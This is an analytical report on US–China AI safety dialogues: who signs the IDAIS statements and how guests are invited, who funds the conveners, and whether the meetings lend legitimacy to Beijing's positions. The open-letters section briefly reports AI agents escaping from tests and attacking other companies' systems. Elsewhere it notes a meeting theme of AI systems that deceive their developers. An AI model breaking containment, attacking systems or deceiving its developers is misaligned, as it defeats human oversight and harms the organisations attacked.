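The share of scientists has fallen. Judging by their positions, about three-quarters of the Ditchley signatories were technical people, compared with about half of those in Venice and Shanghai. The rest were mostly governance scholars, former officials and non-profit staff. The change may be sensible now that the meetings discuss audits and treaties, but it makes the organizers' usual description of the participants as "leading AI scientists" less accurate.

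Few signatories work for companies, and nearly all who do are Chinese. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory employed by a Western AI company. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed any of the four statements. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, is the only Chinese company representative who signed outside China.

### Who is missing

None of the 58 signatories is a prominent China hawk. The closest is probably Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai and had written a paper on competing with China with Eric Schmidt earlier that year. Bowman's employer has also lobbied for tight controls on chip exports. But neither man is known mainly for his views on China, and no member or staffer of the House select committee on China appears on any list. The signatories who have worked in the American government include Ed Felten and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Both served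 in the Obama White House, which would not reassure many hawks.

Well-known sceptics of extreme risk are missing too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks today's language models are overrated and heading for a dead end. He has not signed any of the four statements. All four warn of catastrophe, so a sceptic would be unlikely to sign, and the lists can't show whether one attended and declined. At least one prominent guest, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, did not sign, though IDAIS names him as an attendee in Shanghai. His absence from the list may mean very little, because two of his researchers signed.

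No serving American official, Chinese minister or Chinese diplomat has signed, but it is hard to say which Chinese signatories count as government. Two Shanghai signatories worked for CAICT, the academy under the industry ministry. Three signatories in Beijing came from the Beijing Academy of AI. Guest and colleagues call it a "quasi-government organization" funded by the central and city governments, and say it arguably has no American equivalent.

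The Brookings–Tsinghua teams, by contrast, include former officials and retired officers, chosen because they understand how armed forces work and know people who still run them. A few Chinese members are kept anonymous, which is close to a compromise Guest and colleagues suggest, where organizers publish only some of the names. Members can also disagree more freely about the technology, because nobody has to sign a warning about it. But people with Colin Kahl's background are no substitute for hawks. Kahl served under Biden, and the dialogue's known American members all think talking to China is worth their time.

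### How people get invited

The organizers don't explain on the IDAIS website how they choose guests, but many of the signatories work for a founder or a host. He Tianxing and Xu Wei, for example, both hold posts at two institutes that Yao leads, one of which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. The president of the Berggruen Institute signed when her institute hosted the Venice meeting. Russell also helped supervise the doctorates of Gleave and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT researcher who signed two statements.

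Guests' institutions have also become hosts, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did after two of its researchers signed in Venice. Heide keeps up these contacts between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS reported that he led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London dialogue.

Most academic conferences find participants in the same way, and there is nothing sinister about it. But people who find each other through friends and former students tend to share opinions, and an able researcher without those connections may never hear about the meeting.

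The steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes many of the same people. Singapore AISI lists 14 members, eight of whom had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. All five members from Chinese institutions had signed a statement or attended an IDAIS meeting. If the two groups recommend similar research, those recommendations are therefore not two independent opinions.

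### Four Chinese participants and their official ties

Andrew Yao is a computer scientist who spent most of his career in the United States before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. He later gave up his American citizenship and became a full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In June 2024, three months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines, Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work training Chinese scientists. Few Chinese academics have more standing with the leadership, though Yao is not an official.

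Ya-Qin Zhang is harder to classify. He is usually counted as one of the two Chinese founders of IDAIS because his employer is Chinese, but a hawk would be wrong to picture him as a cadre. Tsinghua AIR describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for scientists who are not Chinese citizens, and he worked at Microsoft for many years before he joined Baidu.

Xue Lan is the closest of the four to policymaking. IDAIS lists him as dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, which mostly teaches foreign students, and as head of an institute on AI governance. He has also served as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the national expert committee that wrote China's AI governance principles in 2019. An American who looked him up on the IDAIS website would find neither of these roles, though they are the main reason both to talk to him and to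 treat his words with some care.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and also works on AI governance in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists him as a contributor, along with people from Lenovo, Nokia's Shanghai subsidiary and Moscow's main diplomatic university. China's internet regulator helps run the conference.

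Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants had to theirs. They thought this might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted it, but they saw no reason to exclude anyone. They also advised making clear how little influence participants may have over their institutions. Otherwise, if a professor argued for caution and his university then did something reckless, the others might conclude that he had deceived them.

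Like other Chinese academics, all four can discuss technical dangers, and even gaps in regulation, much more freely than the leadership or the army. A professor can fairly safely warn about deceptive models, but one who told foreigners that the People's Liberation Army was fielding unsafe weapons could face much worse consequences than not being invited again.

Travel restrictions also limit which Chinese participants can attend. Staff at public universities generally need their employer's approval to go abroad for work, and the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Yao and Zhang both went to London in April 2026, so senior academics can evidently still get permission to visit Europe. Younger researchers and company staff may find it harder, which would help explain why so many of them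 sign only when the meeting is in China.

### Open letters

Open letters provide a rough check on how participants are selected, because scientists can usually sign one without being invited to a dialogue. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng both signed it, five months before they went to Ditchley. IDAIS did not yet exist, so its dialogues could not have persuaded them to make their fears public.

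In October 2025, a much bolder statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support. More than 1,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* mentions no Chinese signatory, though it names only the most famous supporters. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist and one of the best-known China hawks in American politics, also signed. So some hawks fear advanced AI and are willing to sign a warning about it, but they don't appear on IDAIS statements.

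The October 2026 letter was narrower. After AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems, 463 experts from 34 countries asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containing such models and to receive developers' reports of failures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* names Hinton, Bengio and Russell as signatories, but again nobody from China.

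Smaller appeals have attracted some Chinese support, mostly from people already in the circle. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks* invites others to ask to join. Its signatories include Yao, Zeng, Tse and Weiwen Zhang, a biosecurity specialist at Tianjin University who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. *Individual Signatories*, the list for the global red lines campaign, includes Tang Jie and Tse among the initial names.

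A Chinese scientist has good reasons to avoid an open letter even if he agrees with it. It may reach him late and in English, and he can't know who else will sign or what a foreign campaign group will do with his name. At an IDAIS meeting, he can argue over the wording, and respected Chinese colleagues will sign next to him. If this is right, careful invitations both find Chinese scientists who are worried about AI and make it safe for them to say so, and fewer would probably sign through an open process.

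### What "consensus" means after selection

IDAIS calls its texts consensus statements, but they record a consensus only among the people who signed them and don't show how common those views are. An organizer with good contacts could bring the same 13 senior Chinese AI researchers together in Beijing, and get the same statement, whether one in ten or nine in ten of China's senior AI researchers feared losing control of the technology.

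An anonymous survey of randomly chosen Chinese researchers would be a much better way to find out what most of them think. Open letters wouldn't establish this, because only people who agree sign them.

The handbook contains a fair reply. Guest and colleagues wanted a public statement to show that "some experts" in both countries were concerned, because each government might otherwise neglect safety on the assumption that the other would. For that purpose, selection hardly matters. If an American official believes that no serious Chinese scientist cares about catastrophic risks, Yao's signature disproves this, however Yao was chosen. The statement's details are also informative, because people who share a fear can still disagree about audits or who should approve a new model.

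The Chinese participants' official ties also make their signatures better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. Someone with Xue's roles is unlikely to endorse a proposal he knows the leadership strongly opposes. But the same constraint makes his signature weaker evidence of what he would say if he could speak freely.

The reply is less convincing when the organizers present the statements as what the world's leading scientists want governments to do. Legislators who hear that will reasonably assume that the group included people who needed persuading. It would help to invite a few hawks, as the handbook advises, and a few scientists who think the danger is exaggerated. They might refuse to sign, but IDAIS could publish their objections next to the statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams did something like this with their glossaries.

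## Who pays for the dialogues?

Private Western foundations fund much of the work of Brookings and the Safe AI Forum, while the Chinese partners are mostly public institutions or have state backing. Known grants to the Safe AI Forum total about $2.7 million. There is no comparable figure for the Brookings dialogue or Concordia AI.

Most of the evidence comes from donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for a few wealthy people to make, publishes a list of those grants. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* reports two more grants, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* reports another two.

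| Convener or host | Funder | Amount | Year | Document | Not disclosed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation | Not given | By 2024 | Article by Brookings | Amounts, dates, each donor's share |
| Safe AI Forum | Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 | 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund list | Spending on each meeting |
| Safe AI Forum, for IDAIS | Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 | 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund list | Spending on each meeting |
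| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 | Not given | Open Philanthropy grant page | Dates, size of each of the two grants |
| Safe AI Forum, for IDAIS | Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | Packard Foundation grant page | Spending on each meeting |
| Safe AI Forum, for IDAIS | Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Packard Foundation grant page | Spending on each meeting |
| Venice co-host | Berggruen Institute | Not given | 2024 | IDAIS website | What the institute paid for |
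| Shanghai co-hosts | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not given | 2025 | IDAIS website | What either host paid for |
| Concordia AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Clients, donors, budget |

### Brookings' two donors

In 2024 Brookings wrote that funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation had allowed the two teams to meet regularly in neutral countries. This wording suggests that the foundations paid for the meetings as a whole, possibly including the Chinese team's travel. Brookings' annual reports group donors by broad ranges of donation size, so they don't show how much went to this dialogue.

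Minderoo is the foundation of Andrew Forrest, who credited the dialogue's glossary with progress on the nuclear pledge. He made his fortune from Fortescue, a mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a financial interest in calm relations with Beijing.

The investor Nicolas Berggruen chairs the Berggruen Institute, which has worked with Tsinghua and Fudan universities, organized a series of "Understanding China" conferences, and opened a research center with Peking University. Berggruen said the center would help his institute see the world "in a less fractious and compartmentalized way". Peking University later made him an honorary trustee. Honorary titles are common in philanthropy, but hawks associate such courtesies with the united front.

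Both donors were working with Tsinghua CISS before the dialogue started. According to the Berggruen Institute (2019), they and CISS supported the July 2019 World Peace Forum in Beijing, which focused particularly on AI that year and opened with a speech by China's vice president, Wang Qishan. This appears to be the forum after which Brookings approached Fu Ying about a regular dialogue.

The donors may therefore have helped bring Brookings and Tsinghua together, rather than just paying for a project the two had already designed. If so, they influenced whether the dialogue happened at all, which matters more than influencing one meeting's agenda. But according to Chris Meserole, Brookings had its own reason for wanting the talks, which was his worry about an AI arms race.

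### The Safe AI Forum's grants

More than four-fifths of the Safe AI Forum's known funding came from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype, invests in AI companies and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to Digital Watch. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the Ditchley and Shanghai statements.

Tallinn's two gifts reached the Forum by different routes. The $580,000 came through a process in which outside assessors judge applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its funders' priorities play "a guiding role" in that process, though the assessors may depart from them.

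The $500,000 came through a smaller committee that approaches groups itself and doesn't accept applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters at a time, and the voters approve or reject them. The committee sometimes pays for specific projects it proposes, but its gift to IDAIS was for general support, so the Forum could decide how to spend it.

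Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists the same $1,167,513 on its website, so adding the two entries would count the money twice.

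The Packard Foundation, created by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, is the only known donor to the Forum whose main interests lie outside AI and catastrophic risk. Its second grant was half the size of its first.

The Forum's early finances are hard to separate from FAR.AI's because the Forum was legally part of FAR.AI at first. Tallinn's $580,000 went to FAR.AI for the Forum, while his $500,000 went directly to the Forum's new charity. FAR.AI also received general funding, including $2.16 million over three years from April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024). Some of that may have paid for staff or offices that also benefited the Forum.

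Tax filings show only part of how the dialogues are funded. American charities file a Form 990 every year with their income, spending and the pay of their top staff. But the public copy usually leaves out donors' names and doesn't have to break down spending by meeting, so readers can't use it to find out who paid for a Chinese scientist's flight to Venice, for example.

### What the hosts contributed

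The Berggruen Institute almost certainly provided its own building for the Venice meeting, but it is unclear whether it also paid for hotels, meals or travel. The institute has supported both of the best-known US–China dialogues on AI, by funding the Brookings talks and hosting IDAIS.

Less is known about the meetings in China. The IDAIS website doesn't list who paid the bill at the luxury hotel in Beijing, or what the two Shanghai hosts contributed. The Forum could have covered everything with foreign grants, or the hosts could have used Chinese public money.

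Tallinn's money may have helped fund both partners' work on the London meeting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $311,000 from him in 2025 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the meeting the following April. The grant was for general support, so it may not have paid for any work on IDAIS.

### Concordia AI and China's rules on foreign money

Concordia AI could get income from consulting fees, foreign grants, and Chinese grants or contracts. Foreign grants would make it depend on donors who want Chinese AI safety work to look promising, and could make Chinese officials suspicious.

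Concordia's work with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory may have brought in some Chinese money, though it is unclear whether the laboratory paid Concordia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious possible foreign source, but its published recommendations for 2024 to 2026 include no grant to Concordia, which makes it a less likely one. Other foreign donors remain possible, and a donor could also pay Concordia's Singapore office.

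Chinese law makes foreign grants difficult. A law in force since January 2017 requires a foreign non-profit either to register an office in mainland China, under police supervision and with an approved Chinese sponsor, or to report each temporary activity to the police through a Chinese partner. That partner must be a government body, a public institution or a registered social organization, not an ordinary company. Chinese groups may not accept money from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. Foreign non-profits also may not fund political or profit-making activities in China. Separate rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities.

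The effect on Concordia depends on its legal form, which isn't clear from the label "social enterprise". If Concordia is a company, a foreign foundation could probably buy a report or an event from it more easily than give it a grant. The money would then count as consulting income, even though it came from a charity with views about AI risk. Concordia could clear up much of the doubt by publishing what shares of its income come from Chinese companies, Chinese public bodies and foreign buyers.

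Under the same law, a Western donor can rarely pay for a meeting in China without involving a state-approved institution.

### How the Chinese partners are funded

Tsinghua CISS is part of a public university under the Ministry of Education. Tsinghua gets its money from the state budget, student fees, research contracts and donations. The center's own budget is not public. The center does research for the foreign ministry, but that doesn't show that the ministry pays for the AI dialogue.

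Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute opened in 2020 with the support of the Shanghai government. It is unclear how much of its current budget comes from the city. The institute and the two other institutions that co-hosted IDAIS meetings in China helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Tsinghua University.

The state pays for most advanced research in China, so a rule against partners with public money would exclude nearly every serious Chinese university and laboratory. Public money doesn't make an institute a front for the government, but its directors depend on officials for future budgets and are unlikely to host a meeting those officials dislike.

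### What the money can prove

Hawks often infer that a dialogue's funders and hosts shape its agenda. Some influence is likely, because a convener that wants another grant will avoid annoying its donor, and a host can suggest guests or advise that a subject would cause trouble. But the same pattern of grants would appear if donors chose people who already agreed with them. Bengio and Russell were warning about AI before the Forum existed, so its donors weren't the source of those opinions, though they did help them reach a bigger audience.

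Tallinn's other grants show how hard it is to tell the two apart. In Venice, the scientists recommended research on mechanisms in AI chips that could help verify agreements. In a 2024 funding round for such research, Tallinn gave nearly $2.7 million to three companies, about as much as all known grants to the Forum. The same year he gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, for a program called Safe AI for Humanity. A critic could conclude that Tallinn was paying scientists to endorse his own project, but researchers had been discussing such chips before that round, and he may have funded the work because he found their arguments convincing.

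His grants also don't suggest sympathy for Beijing. In 2024 he gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on chips. He has also supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, which lobbies for tight chip controls. Those investments are a conflict of interest, but they give both men a reason to want American laboratories to stay ahead.

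Conveners can point to several safeguards. Brookings says it has a "diverse array of funders" and that its publications represent only their authors' views, but its dialogue has two named donors, both with ties to China. The Forum has three known donors, and it held its Shanghai and London meetings even though the 2025 and 2026 lists show no new gift from Tallinn. It may still have been spending his earlier money, but he doesn't appear to fund it every year.

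Charitable money is also legally non-partisan, because American charities can't take part in election campaigns. This won't satisfy a Republican hawk who knows that Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats. Money from the American government, like the Pentagon agency funding for the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue, would probably reassure that hawk more. But it would also give Chinese participants good reason to wonder what the Pentagon wanted from them.

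The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 is open to suspicion over both its organizer's donors and its Chinese hosts. The organizer had taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Critics in Washington already distrusted Open Philanthropy, and Politico had reported in 2023 that it was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. The meeting's two local hosts had the backing of the Chinese state. The theme, AI systems that deceive their developers, suited both donors and hosts. The donors had long worried about it, and the hosts could discuss it without mentioning censorship or surveillance. The choice of theme therefore doesn't show whether either group steered the meeting.

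Comparing meetings in different places helps show how much the hosts influenced them. If Chinese hosts controlled the text, the Beijing statement should favour China more than the European ones do. But it avoids the same disputes as the European statements and doesn't ask for relief from chip controls. The hosts' influence is easier to see in the guest list, since a much larger share of the guests were Chinese in Beijing than at Ditchley. The comparison can't show whether Chinese participants blocked some subjects wherever the group met.

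Better evidence would be a draft agenda from which a host removed a topic, or a case of a donor withdrawing money over a statement. No example of either is publicly known. The Forum could at least publish a short budget for each meeting, naming who paid for the venue, flights and hotels. This would cost almost nothing and show whether Chinese public money funded American participants' travel.

Chinese hosts probably have more leverage than Western donors because they are harder to replace. If Tallinn objected to an agenda, the Forum could ask another foundation for half a million dollars, but no foundation's money would get it another meeting with senior officials in Beijing if Chinese authorities objected.

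## Do the dialogues lend legitimacy to the Chinese state's positions?

Chinese officials can benefit from a dialogue without changing the statement it produces. If Geoffrey Hinton signs a statement about cooperation in Shanghai, state media can mention him alongside Beijing's proposals, and readers may assume he supports them. Chinese outlets have done a little of this. But the statement that IDAIS scientists released in Shanghai in July 2025 differs a good deal from the governance plan released at the World AI Conference the next day. The best-known American complaint of this kind was about a senator's panel in Washington, not about the Safe AI Forum, Concordia AI or Brookings.

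### How the objection works

A dialogue could win Beijing support that it couldn't win by speaking for itself, even if nobody lies and the Western scientists believe everything they sign. Suppose a Western convener invites a Tsinghua professor who advises a Chinese ministry on AI. The convener introduces him as a leading scientist, so the other guests take him for a neutral expert, but he takes only positions that Beijing will accept. The Westerners want an agreement, so the joint text includes phrases that Chinese officials like, such as "global public good", and leaves out censorship and the army. A Chinese diplomat then tells ministers from Africa and Asia that Nobel laureates agree with China's approach.

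Michael Sobolik, a China specialist now at the conservative Hudson Institute, made a similar argument to Fox News during the Biden administration. Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador to China, had agreed to speak at a forum in Hong Kong, and Sobolik said he was "legitimizing Beijing's malign influence". He said the united front allows the Party to "advance its interests in America with American voices".

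That forum was unrelated to the AI dialogues. The China-United States Exchange Foundation hosted it, and the foundation's founder had been a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the main united front assembly. The Safe AI Forum is a very different host, an American charity with Western donors. Sobolik's remark explains what hawks fear, but it isn't evidence about the scientists' meetings.

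### Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a panel at the Capitol on existential risk from AI. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that Xue and Zeng joined online from China. The panel was not an IDAIS event, though at least three of the four guests had signed IDAIS statements. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

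The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng agreed that warnings of human extinction were not exaggerated, and said nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue called international efforts to manage the risks "fragmented", which he blamed on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics.

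Xue then described how China regulates AI. He said officials write rules quickly, correct them later, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He conceded that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". Later he rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race, and proposed "safe zones" where their scientists could work together on safety standards. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

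The transcript partly supports the hawks. Sanders did tell the audience that Xue chaired China's national expert committee on AI governance and that Zeng belonged to it. But he didn't mention that the committee works under the science ministry, and he introduced Xue as a senior fellow at Brookings, which would have reassured many people in the room. Zeng later said that scientists must keep "a very independent role", and pointed out that all four speakers came from science or science policy. A viewer could easily have concluded that Zeng and Xue were as free to criticize their government as Tegmark was to criticize his.

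No one on the panel asked about Chinese censorship or surveillance. When Sanders brought up the harm that social media and AI do to children, Xue answered that China had recently made rules to ensure that online information is accurate and true. In China, officials decide what is true, and they use that power against political speech as well as scams. Sanders thanked him and moved on, so viewers heard a rather flattering account of Chinese regulation from one of the people who helped design it.

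On the other hand, neither Chinese guest asked for relief from American chip controls, which nobody on the panel brought up. Zeng also took a position that the Chinese government has not, saying that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, presumably the one from October 2025. A halt would bind Chinese companies too, which suggests he wasn't acting as a government mouthpiece.

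### What the critics said, and how Sanders answered

Before the panel began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

Sobolik was milder. He told Fox News (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should be asking about child safety and lost jobs, but shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in those discussions. He objected to Sanders involving Xue and Zeng, and that objection would apply even if everything they said was true.

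Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, was more concerned with fairness. He noted Tsinghua's "direct ties" to the Party and that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had also stopped the founders from leaving the country during the review. Harrigan wrote that China was shutting American companies out while Sanders wanted to give it "a seat at the table".

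The Manus case shows that Beijing guards its AI companies closely, but not that two professors misled anyone about the dangers of AI. "A seat at the table" is an exaggeration, since panel guests don't vote on anything. But Harrigan is right that the openness goes one way. It is hard to imagine a Chinese legislator hosting a livestream in Beijing where two advisers to the American government criticized China's AI policy.

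*Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, was a cruder attack. It called Xue and Zeng "state-aligned figures" who were "not independent academics", which is a fair warning about the posts they hold. But it also claimed that everyone involved wanted to halt American technological progress, though neither Chinese speaker said anything about slowing America alone.

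Much of the anger was about a bill that Sanders had introduced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new AI data centers until Congress passed broad regulation. Even Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* linked the panel to Chinese state media, which were promoting American campaigns against data centers. The left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026) reported that Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security and brought up his visit to the Soviet Union. Xue and Zeng didn't mention data centers, so these critics would have had much the same complaint about Sanders whoever he had invited.

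The unease extended beyond the right. The Washington Post published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (Axios, 2026) described the idea of a race with China as dominant in both parties.

Sanders's office didn't respond to Fox News in time for its article. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a good reply to people who oppose all contact, but a poor one to the legitimacy objection, because Americans know whom Xi represents, while few would know how freely Xue can speak. Sanders could have made a better case by pointing out that he had announced his guests' official posts at the start.

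On the panel, Tegmark argued that neither government wants to be overthrown by its own machines, so the two could cooperate to prevent this without trusting each other. That may be a reason for governments to talk, but it doesn't settle whether an American senator should give Chinese government advisers a public platform.

Two weeks later, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". Hawks should probably worry more about the information sharing than about the panel, because it could help Chinese laboratories build better models, depending on what the scientists shared. The panel was livestreamed and revealed nothing secret.

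### What Tsinghua made of the panel

Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, published its account a week after the event. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) described a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars. The speakers agreed that the danger was serious, but they issued no joint text, and Zeng said he disagreed with Krueger about humanity's prospects alongside superintelligent machines.

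The institute also reported that participants wanted AI governance treated as a "global public good", a phrase that does not appear in the transcript. The institute credited Xue with proposing that the two countries recognize each other's standards and monitor risks together, but he had spoken only of developing standards, technology and protocols.

Each of these changes is small, and university press offices commonly make their deans' remarks sound better. But the public-good phrase and the mutual recognition of safety work both appear in official Chinese proposals on AI. Anyone who read only Tsinghua's account would think the Americans had come closer to Beijing's position than they had.

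### Have hawks named the main conveners?

Sobolik, Harrigan and Bessent didn't name the Safe AI Forum, Concordia AI or Brookings in their quoted remarks about the panel, even though Brookings came up on stage when Sanders introduced Xue. It is unclear whether any prominent hawk has accused one of the three organizations of legitimizing Beijing.

Hawks may not object to these groups, or may never have heard of them. The Safe AI Forum is small, and Brookings deliberately kept its dialogue quiet for years. Either way, it would be wrong to say that hawks are campaigning against organizations they haven't mentioned. Bessent's complaint was about foreigners telling Americans how to regulate AI, and it doesn't obviously apply to a closed meeting of scientists in Venice or London.

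The argument can still be tested on IDAIS, whoever makes it. The Shanghai meeting is the best test because it took place in China with state-backed hosts, just before a conference where the Chinese government presented its own plans.

### Four days in Shanghai

Hinton arrived in Shanghai on 22 July 2025, reportedly his first visit to China. On 24 July, he met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary. Andrew Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie also attended, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). Chen told them that "together" they could build a global governance framework for AI. In the official account, the guests gave the uncontroversial reply that progress "must be balanced with safety".

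At a press conference on the evening of the 25th, Yao and other scientists presented the IDAIS statement, which they called the Shanghai Consensus. Geopolitechs (2025) reported that journalists had expected Hinton, but he didn't come.

The next morning, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference. He said AI should be a global public good and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. The conference then released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Hinton gave a keynote the same day.

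This sequence looks bad for the organizers. The scientists had called for an international body to coordinate on AI risks, and within a day Premier Li offered to host one. A Chinese diplomat could present the offer as an answer to their request, even though his proposed organization would also promote innovation and help poorer countries adopt AI.

But Li's proposal, like the Action Plan, came too soon after the statement to be a response to it. The statement, which a few dozen scientists issued the night before, also can't have added much to Li's prestige. More than 1,000 guests attended the opening, the UN Secretary-General gave remarks, and over 30 countries and international organizations joined a ministerial meeting.

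Hinton's presence probably lent Beijing more legitimacy than anything in the statement. He was the most prominent guest at the conference, and the IDAIS meeting was one of the main reasons for his trip, according to Geopolitechs. If the invitation to IDAIS helped bring him to Shanghai, the organizers indirectly gave the conference its best-known speaker.

### The statement and the Action Plan compared

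Geopolitechs published an English version of the Action Plan and a summary of the scientists' statement, so readers can compare the two point by point.

| The scientists' demand | Closest part of the Action Plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checks and third-party assessments before a model's release | Risk assessments and systems for testing (point 10) | No outside assessors, and no requirement to test before release |
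| Developers warn governments when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Sharing of threat information and emergency response (point 10) | No levels of ability, and no duty on developers |
| Red lines that other countries can verify | "Tiered and categorized management" (point 10) | No forbidden behaviour |
| An international body linking national AI safety agencies | A scientific panel and a dialogue under the UN (point 11) | Broader subject, with the UN as the main channel |
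| Common methods for evaluation and verification | Technical standards, mutual recognition of safety testing platforms (points 8 and 12) | No way to verify that anyone keeps a commitment |
| Research on systems that are safe by design | Investment in interpretability, transparency and safety (point 10) | No call to build safety in from the start |

The two texts overlap on testing, sharing information and funding research, all of which most governments support anyway. The plan contains no third-party assessments or red lines, and it doesn't mention AI systems that deceive their developers, the subject the scientists had spent the week on. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Most of the others cover topics such as industry, data, energy and digital infrastructure.

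Several of Beijing's demands are missing from the summary of the scientists' statement. In point 2 of the plan, Beijing asks countries to "reduce and eliminate technological barriers", which would presumably include American chip controls. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and on the UN as the main forum, where China has many friends among developing countries. If Chinese hosts had used the meeting to get Western signatures on Beijing's policy, they would most have wanted to include these demands.

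IDAIS's wording is a little closer to the Chinese state's than its policies are. IDAIS (2025) wrote that advanced AI should remain "controllable and aligned with human intentions and values". A year earlier, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) had listed "controllability" among the qualities AI should have. But Western researchers were using similar language before the declaration. Stuart Russell, one of the IDAIS founders, published a book on "the problem of control" in 2019.

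"Global public good" is a more awkward case. The scientists in Venice titled their 2024 statement "AI Safety as a Global Public Good", while Premier Li applied the phrase to AI as a whole. Economists use "public good" for something that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a weather forecast. Safety research fits this definition well, since a Chinese laboratory that publishes a better test for deception loses nothing when an American one uses it. AI services fit less well because they run on scarce chips and electricity. Li was talking about sharing technology, especially with developing countries, so he meant something different from the scientists, but the two uses could easily be confused.

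### How Chinese media used the scientists

China Daily (2025) published an article that August in which this seems to have happened, and it is the clearest known example of what hawks warn about. The article praised "the plan", apparently the Action Plan, as representing "a growing international consensus". In the next sentence, it reported that Yoshua Bengio had observed that AI products should be treated as global public goods. Bengio spoke at the conference and may well have said something like this. The article didn't claim that he had endorsed the plan, but most readers would assume he had.

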